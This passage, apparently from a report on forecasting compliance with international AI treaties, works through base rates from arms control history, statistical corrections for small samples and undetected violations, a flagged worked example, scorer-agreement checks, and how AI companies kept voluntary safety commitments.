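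Several of these decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. If the INF ban after 2001 counts as a separate, remotely observed provision, the inspected class rises to 8 of 8 and the remotely observed class falls to 8 of 10. Russia missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying chemical weapons by five years, and the United States missed it by eleven. If such delays count as material, the inspected class has 5 of 8. If the two ABM rules count as one provision, the remotely observed class has 5 of 6. None of these changes produces a reliable difference between the two classes.

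The intervals come from the Wilson formula, which behaves sensibly with small samples. If parties kept a share p of n cases, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

When all 8 of 8 past provisions in a class were kept, the formula gives a range of 68–100% for the compliance rate. The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula assumes the cases are independent, and all eight involve the same two governments.

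A record of 8 of 8 doesn't justify a forecast of 100%. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 8 of 8 into 9 of 10. The starting rate for both classes is therefore 90%.

No sound count exists of how often self-reported provisions were kept, so the table gives a range of 40% to 85%. The weight limits on warships suggest the low end. The high end is slightly below the rate for the better-checked classes, because there is no good reason to expect less checking to improve compliance when the temptation to cheat is the same.

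For unchecked provisions, the compliance range is 50% to 80%. The low end is the American and Soviet record under the biological weapons ban, where one of the two complied. The high end is the record of the five permanent members of the Security Council if China complied. Even before any correction for undetected violations, this range is best treated as a ceiling for a provision that parties badly want to break. It overlaps almost completely with the self-reported range, perhaps because rivals can eventually discover that a ship is too heavy but may never find a secret laboratory.

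A cell is marked "too thin" if it has fewer than six cases.

| Class | Kept throughout | Kept for the first five years | 95% interval | Starting rate over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 7 of 8 (88%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 68–100% for five years | 90% |
| Remotely observed | 7 of 8 (88%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 68–100% for five years | 90% |
| Self-reported | 2 of 5 (40%), too thin | No sound count | 12–77% throughout, too thin | 40–85%, by judgement |
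| Unchecked | 3 or 4 of 5 (60–80%), too thin | 3 or 4 of 5 (60–80%), too thin | 23–96% across both counts, too thin | 50–80%, by judgement |

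## Turning a score into a probability of compliance

The compliance rate for a provision's class is only a starting point for a forecast, because the class is often in doubt, the rates rest on very few cases, some past violations never came to light, and an AI treaty would differ from older ones in ways that affect compliance. The calculation deals with these problems in that order.

### When the class is uncertain

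Most of the AI provisions could move to another class if one score changed by a point. Forcing each into its likeliest class hides that doubt, and the forecast then jumps whenever someone revises a score. It is better to weight each class's rate by the probability that the provision belongs to it:

P(kept) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

Here r₁ to r₄ are the rates for the four classes, and the weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1.

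The weights can come from whichever item decides the class. For the training cap on declared clusters, that item is distinguishability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a score of 0, 70% to a score of 1 and 10% to a score of 2 (invented figures). Footprint and access are both high, so the provision has a 20% chance of being unchecked, 70% of being self-reported and 10% of being inspected.

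Weighting matters most when the possible classes have very different rates. A ban on large hidden clusters might have a 70% chance of being inspected and a 30% chance of being self-reported. If parties comply with 90% of inspected provisions and 65% of self-reported ones, the weighted rate is about 83%. Assigning the ban to a single class would give either 90% or 65%, depending on whether experts can recognise a disguised cooling system.

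### No violations in six cases

If a class has six past cases and no violations, its observed violation rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. Six cases would produce no violations 53% of the time if the true rate were 10% (0.9⁶), and 12% of the time even if it were 30%.

Adding half an imaginary violation and half an imaginary success before dividing gives a more sensible estimate:

(0 + 0.5)/(6 + 1) ≈ 7%

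With so few cases, the choice of how much to add affects the answer a good deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the standard choices, which barely matter in many other problems, give sharply different answers when nobody has yet observed the event. Adding a whole violation and a whole success to the six cases gives 12.5% instead of 7%.

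The 90% starting rate for inspected and remotely observed provisions comes from adding one hypothetical case of compliance and one hypothetical violation to eight clean cases. Adding half a case of each would have given 94%. The lower figure seems better because Moscow broke one provision in each class after the first five years.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using outside knowledge of this kind openly. In their example, doctors gave a new contrast agent (a substance that makes X-ray images clearer) to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/167, or 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They start from that record, allow generously for the new agent being worse, and arrive at an upper limit of 0.11%.

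They also warn against using an upper limit as the estimate, even to be cautious. For six clean cases, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 39%. If a forecaster used that limit for each of a treaty's four independent provisions, the estimated chance of all four holding would be 14%, compared with 74% using the 7% estimate. A cautious figure can also make a later result less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of the three researchers tested positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no known false positives. Using the upper limit for the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the average estimate.

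### Drawing small classes towards the overall rate

The estimate for a small class can also draw on data from the other classes. The statistical software project Stan illustrates this with the batting records of 18 baseball players. In his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season, Roberto Clemente got a hit 40% of the time, while Max Alvis managed 16%. The average for all 18 was about 27%. Over the rest of the season, both moved toward that average, with Clemente falling to 35% and Alvis rising to 20%. Their early records had exaggerated the difference between them, as small samples tend to do.

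Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each group's rate part of the way towards the overall rate. If a class has v violations in n cases, and the violation rate across all classes is φ, the estimate is

(v + kφ)/(n + k)

The number k sets how many imaginary cases the overall rate is worth. With an overall rate of 20% and k = 4, both invented, the results are:

| Record | Violation rate before pooling | After pooling |
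|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 13% |
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 42% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 57% |

The forecaster has to choose k by judgement, because four classes, two of them with very little data, are too few to estimate it from. With more data, the forecaster could estimate k from how widely the classes differ, since wider differences justify less pooling.

Pooling also assumes there is no reason to expect one group to be worse than another. Baseball players early in a season fit that assumption reasonably well, but treaty classes don't. On the more favourable count, the unchecked class has one violation in five cases, while the three classes with a usable five-year count together have one in 21. Pooling with k = 4 would cut the estimated violation rate for the unchecked class from 20% to 13%, because governments complied with provisions that rivals were watching. That change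 is probably in the wrong direction, so the worked forecast below doesn't pool the unchecked class with the others.

### Violations that nobody found

If nobody makes false accusations, the correction for undetected violations is

true violation rate = observed violation rate ÷ detection probability

An observed violation rate of 10% becomes 20% after correction if half of all violations are detected, 100% if a tenth are, and an impossible 200% if a twentieth are. So the correction works tolerably well only where detection is good.

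Epidemiologists use a fuller version to correct disease counts for imperfect tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give it as

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (detection probability + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of compliant parties that nobody accuses of a violation. If it is 100%, the formula reduces to the simple division above. If it is 95%, one in twenty compliant parties is falsely accused. An observed violation rate of 10% and a detection probability of 50% then give a true rate of 11% instead of 20%, so most of the correction disappears. False accusations happen in arms control, as with Iraq before the 2003 war.

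The correction also magnifies chance errors. If observers found one violation in ten cases, the standard error of the observed rate is about 9 percentage points. Dividing by a detection probability of 50% doubles it to 19 points, and dividing by 10% raises it to 95 points. Even with a good test, when Edwards and colleagues corrected an HIV rate of 5.3% among 225 pregnant women to 2.4%, the standard error was 3.7 points, which is larger than the corrected rate.

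When nobody knows the detection probability, they suggest trying a range of plausible values and dropping any that give impossible results. For unchecked provisions, the observed violation rate is 20% to 40%. If between half and all of the violations have been detected (an invented range), the true rate is between 20% and 80%. Using the middle values, an observed rate of 30% and a detection probability of 75%, gives a true violation rate of 40%, or a compliance rate of 60%.

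Dividing doesn't help with a clean record, because zero divided by anything is zero. A forecaster can instead ask how likely a clean record would be at each possible violation rate. A forecaster who starts out thinking every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely expects a rate of 50%. Six clean cases lower that to 12.5% if every violation would have been detected, but only to 45% if a tenth would have been. Iraq's clean record before 1991 was similarly uninformative.

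A detection probability means little without a time period. If checkers have an independent 20% chance of finding a violation each year, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years.

For the same reason, past and future violations need separate detection probabilities. To correct the historical rate, the forecaster needs the probability that a past violation has been discovered by now, which may be decades after it occurred. For example, a check on the Soviet biological weapons programme five years into the ban might have recorded compliance. For a future violation, the forecaster needs the probability of detection within the forecast period, assuming the state uses the best hiding method available to it.

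### Adjusting for what is different about AI

The remaining adjustments are not based on historical counts, so the forecaster has to choose their size. They are easiest to apply to the odds, which are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of violation. Halving the odds turns 90% into 82% and 60% into 43%. Adjusting the odds this way can't push a probability below 0% or above 100%.

#### The gain from cheating

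The estimated odds of compliance should be lower if cheating would bring a bigger advantage than it did in the past cases. A party's ability to cheat also matters. Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* studied members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from 1968 to 2010 and found that states that had received more international help with nuclear fuel technology were more likely to seek weapons. For an AI treaty, a party that already had plenty of chips and engineers should get a lower estimate than one that would have to build an industry first.

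#### The number of parties

The class rates describe one government at a time. If each of 20 parties has a 95% chance of complying and they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is only 36%. With two parties, each with probability p, the chance that both comply is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their decisions. At r = 0 they decide independently, and at r = 1 they always do the same thing.

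Rivals' decisions are probably linked, because a government has less reason to restrain itself once others stop doing so. Kaplow tested this using the change in the number of NPT violators over the previous three years. For a state already at high risk, moving from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of seeking nuclear weapons. Low-risk states hardly responded. The trend made no significant difference when few members accepted proper inspections, presumably because governments could learn little from a clean record.

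These results don't establish causation, and Kaplow counted violators with hindsight, although some of their programmes were secret at the time. The link remained when he varied his assumptions about who knew what, and when he counted only violators from other regions to rule out a simple reaction to a threatening neighbour. His later book, *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), supports the argument with Japan's deliberations over whether to build a bomb.

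The study doesn't give a correlation for two rivals, so the worked forecast uses an invented value of 0.5. At p = 90%, this gives an 86% chance that both governments comply, which roughly fits the older record. Washington and Moscow both kept all four inspected provisions for five years, and adding one success and one failure to that record gives 5/6, or 83%.

#### The time between detection and advantage

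Because late discovery deters less, the forecaster needs to compare how long a violator would take to benefit from cheating with how long others would take to detect it, agree on what happened and act. Published work on AI contains little about what happens after detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten state that their analysis ends there. In nuclear non-proliferation, detection has not always stopped the violator. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) credits inspectors with exposing North Korea's violations, but the inspectors had no power to stop the country from leaving the treaty and building weapons.

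#### Changes in tools

A provision may move to another class during the forecast period. For example, if a sensor has a 50% chance of being ready at the start of year four of a five-year forecast, it will be in use for one year on average. The forecaster can then average the class weights with and without the sensor, counting the first set for one-fifth and the second for four-fifths. This shortcut gives a result close to that of separate forecasts for each year.

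Some improvements in verification would not need a new treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body impose new limits on how chips operate, such as limits on arithmetic precision, to help inspectors tell AI work from other computing. But verification tools can also become less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that hold up against an adversary with highly capable AI.

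#### Counting checkability twice

The class already reflects footprint, distinguishability and access. If a forecaster puts a research ban in the unchecked class and then lowers its probability of compliance further because inspectors couldn't recognise forbidden research, they have counted the same weakness twice.

Timeliness of detection doesn't affect the choice of reference class, so the forecaster can adjust for it separately, but only where detection is reasonably likely. If a covert project would almost certainly escape notice, the timing of a rare discovery makes little difference. Past unchecked provisions were easier to keep, but an adjustment for the greater temptation to violate an AI treaty already corrects for that, so the forecaster shouldn't lower the odds of compliance again.

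### A worked forecast

Suppose two rival states sign an agreement with one provision of each AI type. The forecast estimates the probability that either government will commit a material violation in the first five years, and treats lawful withdrawal as a separate outcome. In the rest of this section, a dagger (†) marks an invented number. Results calculated from these numbers have no dagger but are no more reliable than the inputs.

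| Provision | What each government promises | Class weights† |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-count limit | To declare every cluster of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | Inspected 70%, self-reported 30% |
| Training-run cap | To allow no unapproved run above 10²⁴ FLOP in a declared data centre | Inspected 22%, self-reported 62%, unchecked 16% |
| Research ban | Not to run, fund or knowingly shelter a prohibited research programme | Self-reported 30%, unchecked 70% |
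| Deployment rule | To allow no public release of a model that hasn't passed agreed tests | Remotely observed 75%, self-reported 25% |

The weights for the training cap account for the possible arrival of new sensors. Without the sensors, the weights would be 10% inspected, 70% self-reported and 20% unchecked†. With them, the weights would be 70% inspected and 30% self-reported†. The sensors have a 50% chance† of arriving at the start of year four†, so the second set of weights counts for one-fifth of the total.

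The class rates, for one government over five years, are:

| Class | Rate used | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 90% | 77–99% | Eight clean cases, with one success and one failure added |
| Remotely observed | 90% | 77–99% | The same |
| Self-reported | 65%† | 40–85% | Judgement |
| Unchecked | 60% | 20–80% | Five cases, corrected with a detection probability of 75%† (50–100%†) |

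For the first two classes, the range covers the middle 80% of the likely values.

For example, the chip limit's weighted rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 65%, or 82.5%, which is odds of 4.7 to 1. A hidden cluster would offer a large gain, which multiplies the odds by 0.8†. It could also finish a banned run within about 28 hours, which multiplies them by 0.8† again. That gives odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that one government complies. If the two governments' compliance has a correlation of 0.5†, the chance that both comply is 0.75² + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 66%.

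| Provision | Weighted rate | Factor for gain† | Factor for time† | One government complies | Both comply | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-count limit | 83% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75% | 66% | 43–88% |
| Training-run cap | 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 56% | 44% | 21–71% |
| Research ban | 62% | 0.5 | 1 | 44% | 32% | 9–58% |
| Deployment rule | 84% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 77% | 57–93% |

The research ban gets the lowest factor for gain because a secret method could make every later model cheaper to train, and nobody could undo the discovery. Its factor for time is 1 to avoid the double counting described above. The deployment rule keeps its weighted rate because a government has little to gain from letting the public use an untested model.

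The ranges come from setting all the class rates to their low ends and then to their high ends. They leave out uncertainty about the weights and factors, so the true uncertainty is greater. Even without it, the ranges for the chip limit and the research ban overlap between 43% and 58%.

These are probabilities that both governments comply, whether or not anyone would discover a violation. A forecasting question may instead be about whether a violation will become publicly known. The research ban has a 68% chance of being broken, but if observers have a 25% chance† of establishing that a violation occurred within the five years, the chance of a publicly known violation is about 17%. A forecaster who confused the two questions would be wrong by about 50 percentage points.

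### The chance that both governments keep all four

If the provisions were independent, the chance would be the product of the four probabilities:

0.66 × 0.44 × 0.32 × 0.77 ≈ 7%

But a war, a change of leader or a dispute over something else could lead a government to abandon the whole agreement at once. Suppose the chance of such a shock within five years is s, that it would break all four provisions, and that without it they would be independent. If the four separate probabilities stay as they are, the chance of keeping everything is

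(1 − s) × [p₁/(1 − s)] × [p₂/(1 − s)] × [p₃/(1 − s)] × [p₄/(1 − s)]

With s = 20%†, the probabilities without the shock rise to 82%, 55%, 40% and 96%. Their product is 17%, and multiplying it by the 80% chance of no shock gives 14%.

A political shock doubles the chance of full compliance because it makes the failures happen together, which leaves more cases in which nothing fails. It adds no risk, since the four forecasts already include the risk of collapse. A forecaster who thinks they leave it out should lower each forecast before doing this calculation.

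The shock also can't be more likely than the failure of the safest provision, the deployment rule. That rule has a 23% chance of failing, so s can't exceed 23% unless that forecast changes. However closely the failures are linked, the chance of compliance with all four provisions can't exceed the 32% chance of compliance with the research ban.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows the chance of keeping all four provisions when one input is changed at a time. It uses the version without a shock, in which the chance is 7% before any input is changed.

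| Input | Low and high settings | All four kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for self-reported provisions | 40% and 85% | 3% and 15% |
| Factors for gain | Applied twice† and left out | 3% and 14% |
| Rate for unchecked provisions | 20% and 80% | 2% and 12% |
| Correlation between the governments | 0.25† and 0.75† | 4% and 11% |
| Rate for inspected and remotely observed provisions | 77% and 99% | 4% and 10% |
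| New sensors for the training cap | Never and from the first day | 7% and 10% |

The compliance rate for self-reported provisions affects the forecast most, because all four provisions have some chance of belonging to that class. It is also the one rate not based on a sound historical count. Spending a month checking how many old declarations were true would improve the forecast more than spending it refining the scores for chips.

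For the research ban alone, the unchecked rate matters more than the self-reported rate. Increasing the unchecked rate from 20% to 80% raises the chance that both governments comply from 12% to 49%, while varying the self-reported rate across its full range only moves that chance from 25% to 38%. More cases would help less here, because the main uncertainty is how many violations went undetected.

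## Testing the scores before relying on them

A forecaster can check the scores by having several people score the same provisions, seeing whether such scores would have predicted how older treaties turned out, and scoring promises that AI companies have already kept or broken.

### Whether two scorers agree

Two or more people score the same provisions from the same text, without conferring. The percentage of matching scores is a poor measure of their agreement, because people who favour the same score will often match by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

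α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the scorers, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to provisions at random. Alpha is 1 when the scorers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people score ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 scores are 0, they would disagree on about 44% of items by chance. They actually disagree on 40%, which is only slightly less, so alpha is just 0.095.

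On a scale from 0 to 3, a two-point disagreement should count for more than a one-point one, and squaring the differences is a simple way to do that. In this invented example, two people score eight provisions on distinguishability. They agree on every other item.

| Provision | Scorer A | Scorer B | Class from A | Class from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 3 | 3 | Inspected | Inspected |
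| Large hidden clusters | 2 | 1 | Inspected | Self-reported |
| Smaller hidden clusters | 1 | 1 | Self-reported | Self-reported |
| Training cap, declared clusters | 1 | 2 | Self-reported | Inspected |
| Ban on chip research | 2 | 2 | Inspected | Inspected |
| Research ban, declared laboratories | 1 | 1 | Self-reported | Self-reported |
| Research ban, covert state projects | 0 | 1 | Unchecked | Self-reported |
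| Public release | 2 | 2 | Remotely observed | Remotely observed |

The average squared difference between the two scorers is 3/8, or 0.375. The average squared difference between two scores picked at random from all sixteen is 1.325. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.375/1.325, or about 0.72. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's customary standard of at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions, so these scores would support only tentative conclusions.

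The classes would not pass. All three disagreements cross a boundary between classes, so the scorers agree on the class of only five of the eight provisions. Alpha for the classes, counting every mismatch equally, is 0.46. Since the class sets the base rate, this figure should decide whether the scores pass.

Eight provisions are also too few for a stable result. If scorer B had given covert state projects a 0, alpha for the scores would have risen from 0.72 to 0.84.

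A study that graded real AI promises had a similar problem. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two people independently answer 480 yes-or-no questions about company conduct. The two scorers agreed on 363 (75.6%), which the researchers call substantial agreement. But if each scorer said yes about 53% of the time, the rate in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half the questions by chance, which puts alpha at roughly 0.51. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the promises.

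Two scorers with the same training can make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't make their scores correct. Recruiting scorers from both sides of a treaty would help, because they are less likely to share assumptions about what a government could hide.

### Redrafting the items that divide scorers

The ranges given earlier for the AI provisions suggest where scorers will disagree. The range crosses the line between a low score and a high one in 11 of the 20 rows for distinguishability, 11 for footprint, and one for access, which scorers can mostly read from the text. Timeliness has the widest ranges, but it doesn't affect the class.

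The definition of distinguishability doesn't specify a violator, so each scorer has to imagine one. One may picture a company cutting corners, and another an intelligence service with a large budget. A better version would specify the violator and the evidence required. For example, a score of 2 could require a published test in which checkers caught most violations by a team trying to evade them. The training cap would then score 1 today, because detection in the 2026 sensor tests fell below 50% against some unfamiliar disguises.

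Other items need similar repairs. Scorers should rate footprint for a violation of a stated size, such as 1,000 hidden chips. For timeliness, they could write down how many days a violator needs and how many days discovery would take, then compare the two. To score readiness, they currently have to predict when a tool will work, which even specialists disagree about. Scoring what the tool has already done, whether on one chip, on one rack or across a whole site, would leave less room for optimism.

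*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends something similar for company promises. It warns that grading vague commitments directly is highly open to interpretation and suggests first turning them into specific controls that a reviewer can check.

New scorers could practise on environmental treaties. The IEA Database Project, a catalogue of environmental agreements, lists published codings of 211 treaties that record how precise each treaty's goals are and whether it provides for monitoring. Since 147 of the 211 provide for monitoring, a scorer who always answered yes to that question would be right 70% of the time, so this exercise also needs the correction for chance.

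If two careful scorers still choose different classes after a redraft, the forecaster can give each class a weight of 50%.

### Forecasting treaties whose outcome is known

Agreement between scorers shows only that they read the scale in the same way. To find out whether the classes help with forecasting, scorers can rate old provisions using only what people knew at signature. The forecaster then hides one provision's outcome, works out the compliance rate for its class from the remaining cases, and uses it to forecast that outcome. After repeating this for every case, the forecaster compares the results with forecasts that use a single rate for all classes.

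The usual measure for such comparisons is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of compliance, and oᵢ is 1 if the party complied and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the party complies and 0.81 if it does not. If a forecaster gives one provision 90% and another 60%, and the parties comply with only the first, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.36)/2, or 0.185. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

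The counts for the inspected, remotely observed and unchecked classes allow a rough test. Together they contain 21 five-year cases, with one violation if China complied with the biological weapons ban and two if it didn't. Each forecast below is made by hiding one case, then adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the remaining cases.

| Assumption about China | Brier score, separate class rates | Brier score, one pooled rate |
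|---|---|---|
| China complied | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| China did not comply | 0.087 | 0.096 |

Sorting the provisions into classes makes the forecasts 24% worse if China complied and 8% better if it didn't. Whether the method passes the test therefore depends on one unresolved intelligence question. The test also isn't fair, because whoever sorted the provisions already knew how they had turned out.

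If separate rates for each class predict no better than the pooled rate, this test provides no evidence for using separate rates. The differences between classes should then be small unless there is another reason for them, such as violations that would have gone undetected.

### When the scorer knows the outcome

Anyone qualified to score the biological weapons ban probably knows that the Soviet Union secretly broke it. That knowledge makes a 0 for distinguishability look obvious, although a scorer in 1972 might have hoped that defectors or satellites would expose a large programme. Knowing the outcome can bias even an honest scorer, because it makes the signs that pointed to that outcome easier to remember.

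The same problem affects the decision whether to split the INF treaty at 2001. Splitting it would give the inspected class a perfect record. The argument for the split is good, but a scorer who knew about Russia's later violation could find it more convincing than they should.

Some precautions help:

- Give scorers only documents written before signature.
- Have them record which outcomes they already know, and compare their scores for familiar and unfamiliar treaties.
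- Include obscure agreements as well as famous ones.
- Fix the rules for splitting provisions before anyone looks up the outcomes.

Removing country names is worth trying, though a specialist would recognise most arms control treaties from their numerical limits. Using a language model as the scorer doesn't solve the problem, because its training data probably describe the outcomes too.

### Why twenty agreements can't settle the weights

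The historical record is much too small to use for deciding how much each item should count. Six items with four levels each allow 4,096 different sets of scores, but Lippert's data on European arms control cover only nineteen agreements.

Even a large difference between two classes is hard to detect with so few cases. Suppose parties keep 90% of provisions in one class and 70% in another, and a researcher has ten cases from each. The 70% class would do at least as well as the 90% class about 19% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the researcher would need about 60 independent cases in each class. Treaties between the same two governments aren't independent, so the real number is higher.

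Trying many sets of weights increases the risk of choosing one that fits past outcomes by luck. If twenty outcomes were coin tosses and a researcher tested 1,000 unrelated scoring rules, about six rules would predict at least 16 outcomes correctly by chance. The best of them would look accurate but would not help predict the outcome of the next treaty. A forecaster should therefore choose the rules by reasoning, fix them before testing, and use the historical test only to catch large errors.

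### How companies kept their promises to the White House

AI companies have made enough public promises to provide another test. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%.

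| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such content and scored full marks anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only two companies showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
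| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared information with the government |
| Attacking their own models to find flaws | 35% | Only two covered every type of risk listed |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
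| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% | At most one company met all three indicators |

Some of these averages are fragile. The study's abstract puts weight security at 17% instead of 23%, entirely because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table. The 92% for marking AI content is inflated by companies that pass by default because they make no audio or images to label. Among the eight companies that did make audio or images, the average was 84%.

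The results for public reporting are more informative. Anyone can see whether a company has published its model's abilities or its safety evaluations, so the two promises are about equally easy to check. Yet 16 companies kept the promise to publish abilities, and 5 kept the promise to publish safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, while a safety evaluation may embarrass the company. This supports adjusting a base rate for the gain from breaking a promise, however easy the promise is to check.

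### What public evidence leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have kept a promise without publishing any proof, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. If companies never make false claims, the score for a commitment is

score = share that complied × share of those that published proof

Suppose 60% of companies protected their model weights properly and 40% of those described how. The score would be 24%, almost exactly what the study found. The public reporting commitment is a promise to publish, so its 64% score needs no such correction. Compliance with the two commitments could therefore be nearly equal, even though their scores differ by about 40 points.

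Companies have a legitimate reason to keep security details secret, but not to hide rewards for outsiders who find flaws, because a reward nobody has heard of attracts no reports. The 34% for the rewards commitment is therefore better evidence of broken promises than the 23% for weight security.

This is a serious problem for testing the six items. Promises that leave visible traces will score well on footprint and also tend to look kept, so the method would appear to work even if visibility had no effect on whether they were kept. A fairer test would use only promises whose fulfilment has to be public.

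### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) include a promise of that kind. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks would be intolerable and what the company would do about them. In February 2025, when the frameworks were due, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. By November there were twenty signatories, and eight had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That gives a compliance rate of 60% for a promise that is easy to keep and that anyone can check.

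A published safety framework can still fall well short of good risk management practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. In many frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" an important step, which leaves little to check later.

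These grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although xAI had promised in its framework to share such results. One researcher scored each part and others reviewed the scores, so no part was scored twice independently. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They disclose this, but another grader might have been harsher on G42. Scores also depend on the grader's criteria. Meta scores 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of conduct.

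California has since passed a law under which a company that breaks the promises in its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Comparing companies' conduct before and after the law could give some idea of how much a penalty affects compliance.

None of these percentages belongs in a base rate for states. The White House commitments had no inspectors or penalties, so a treaty with both might do better. But a government may want a forbidden system for its own security, and it can use secrecy laws and intelligence services to hide the work. It also watches whether its rival complies. These differences affect compliance in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large the effects are. The company record is more useful for testing whether scorers can apply the items consistently and whether the promises they rate as vague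 are harder to grade.

### When to score again

Scores go out of date as tools, texts and technology change. A forecaster should list in advance the events that will prompt a new score, because otherwise they could easily notice only the news that fits the existing forecast.

| Event | What to rescore | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring tool succeeds in a pilot | Readiness and distinguishability | The pilot needs skilled people trying to evade the tool |
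| A state refuses an inspection | Access, for as long as the refusal lasts | Refusal breaks the duty to admit inspectors but doesn't prove that the site hides anything |
| The parties redraft a clause | All six items | A narrower clause is a new provision and may prevent less |
| The parties lower the training cap | Footprint and timeliness | A tenfold cut lets a violator use a tenth of the chips |
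| A new chip factory opens outside the tracking system | Footprint of hidden clusters | The first chips may reach buyers before anyone notices |
| An insider exposes a secret programme | Distinguishability and timeliness | The leak is evidence of a violation and also evidence that leaks work |

A successful pilot should change the forecast only to the extent that the forecaster had not already expected it to succeed. In the worked forecast, the training cap's weighted rate of 70% already includes a 50% chance that new sensors arrive in year four. If the sensors were ready from the first day, the rate would rise to about 83%, and if they never arrived, it would fall to about 67%. Adding a bonus for good test results to the 83% would count the same evidence twice.

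The effect of a refused inspection on the score depends mainly on whether access returns. A two-day delay over paperwork might not change the score. If inspectors are still waiting after several months, the forecaster should score the access they actually have rather than the access the treaty promises, as with New START after its inspections stopped in 2020.

Redrafting a commitment can hide the fact that it was broken. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, removed them. By then, according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. Someone checking only the final text would find no threshold to apply. The forecaster should keep a dated copy of each version of a clause, and record whether a party was about to break the old version when the new one took effect.
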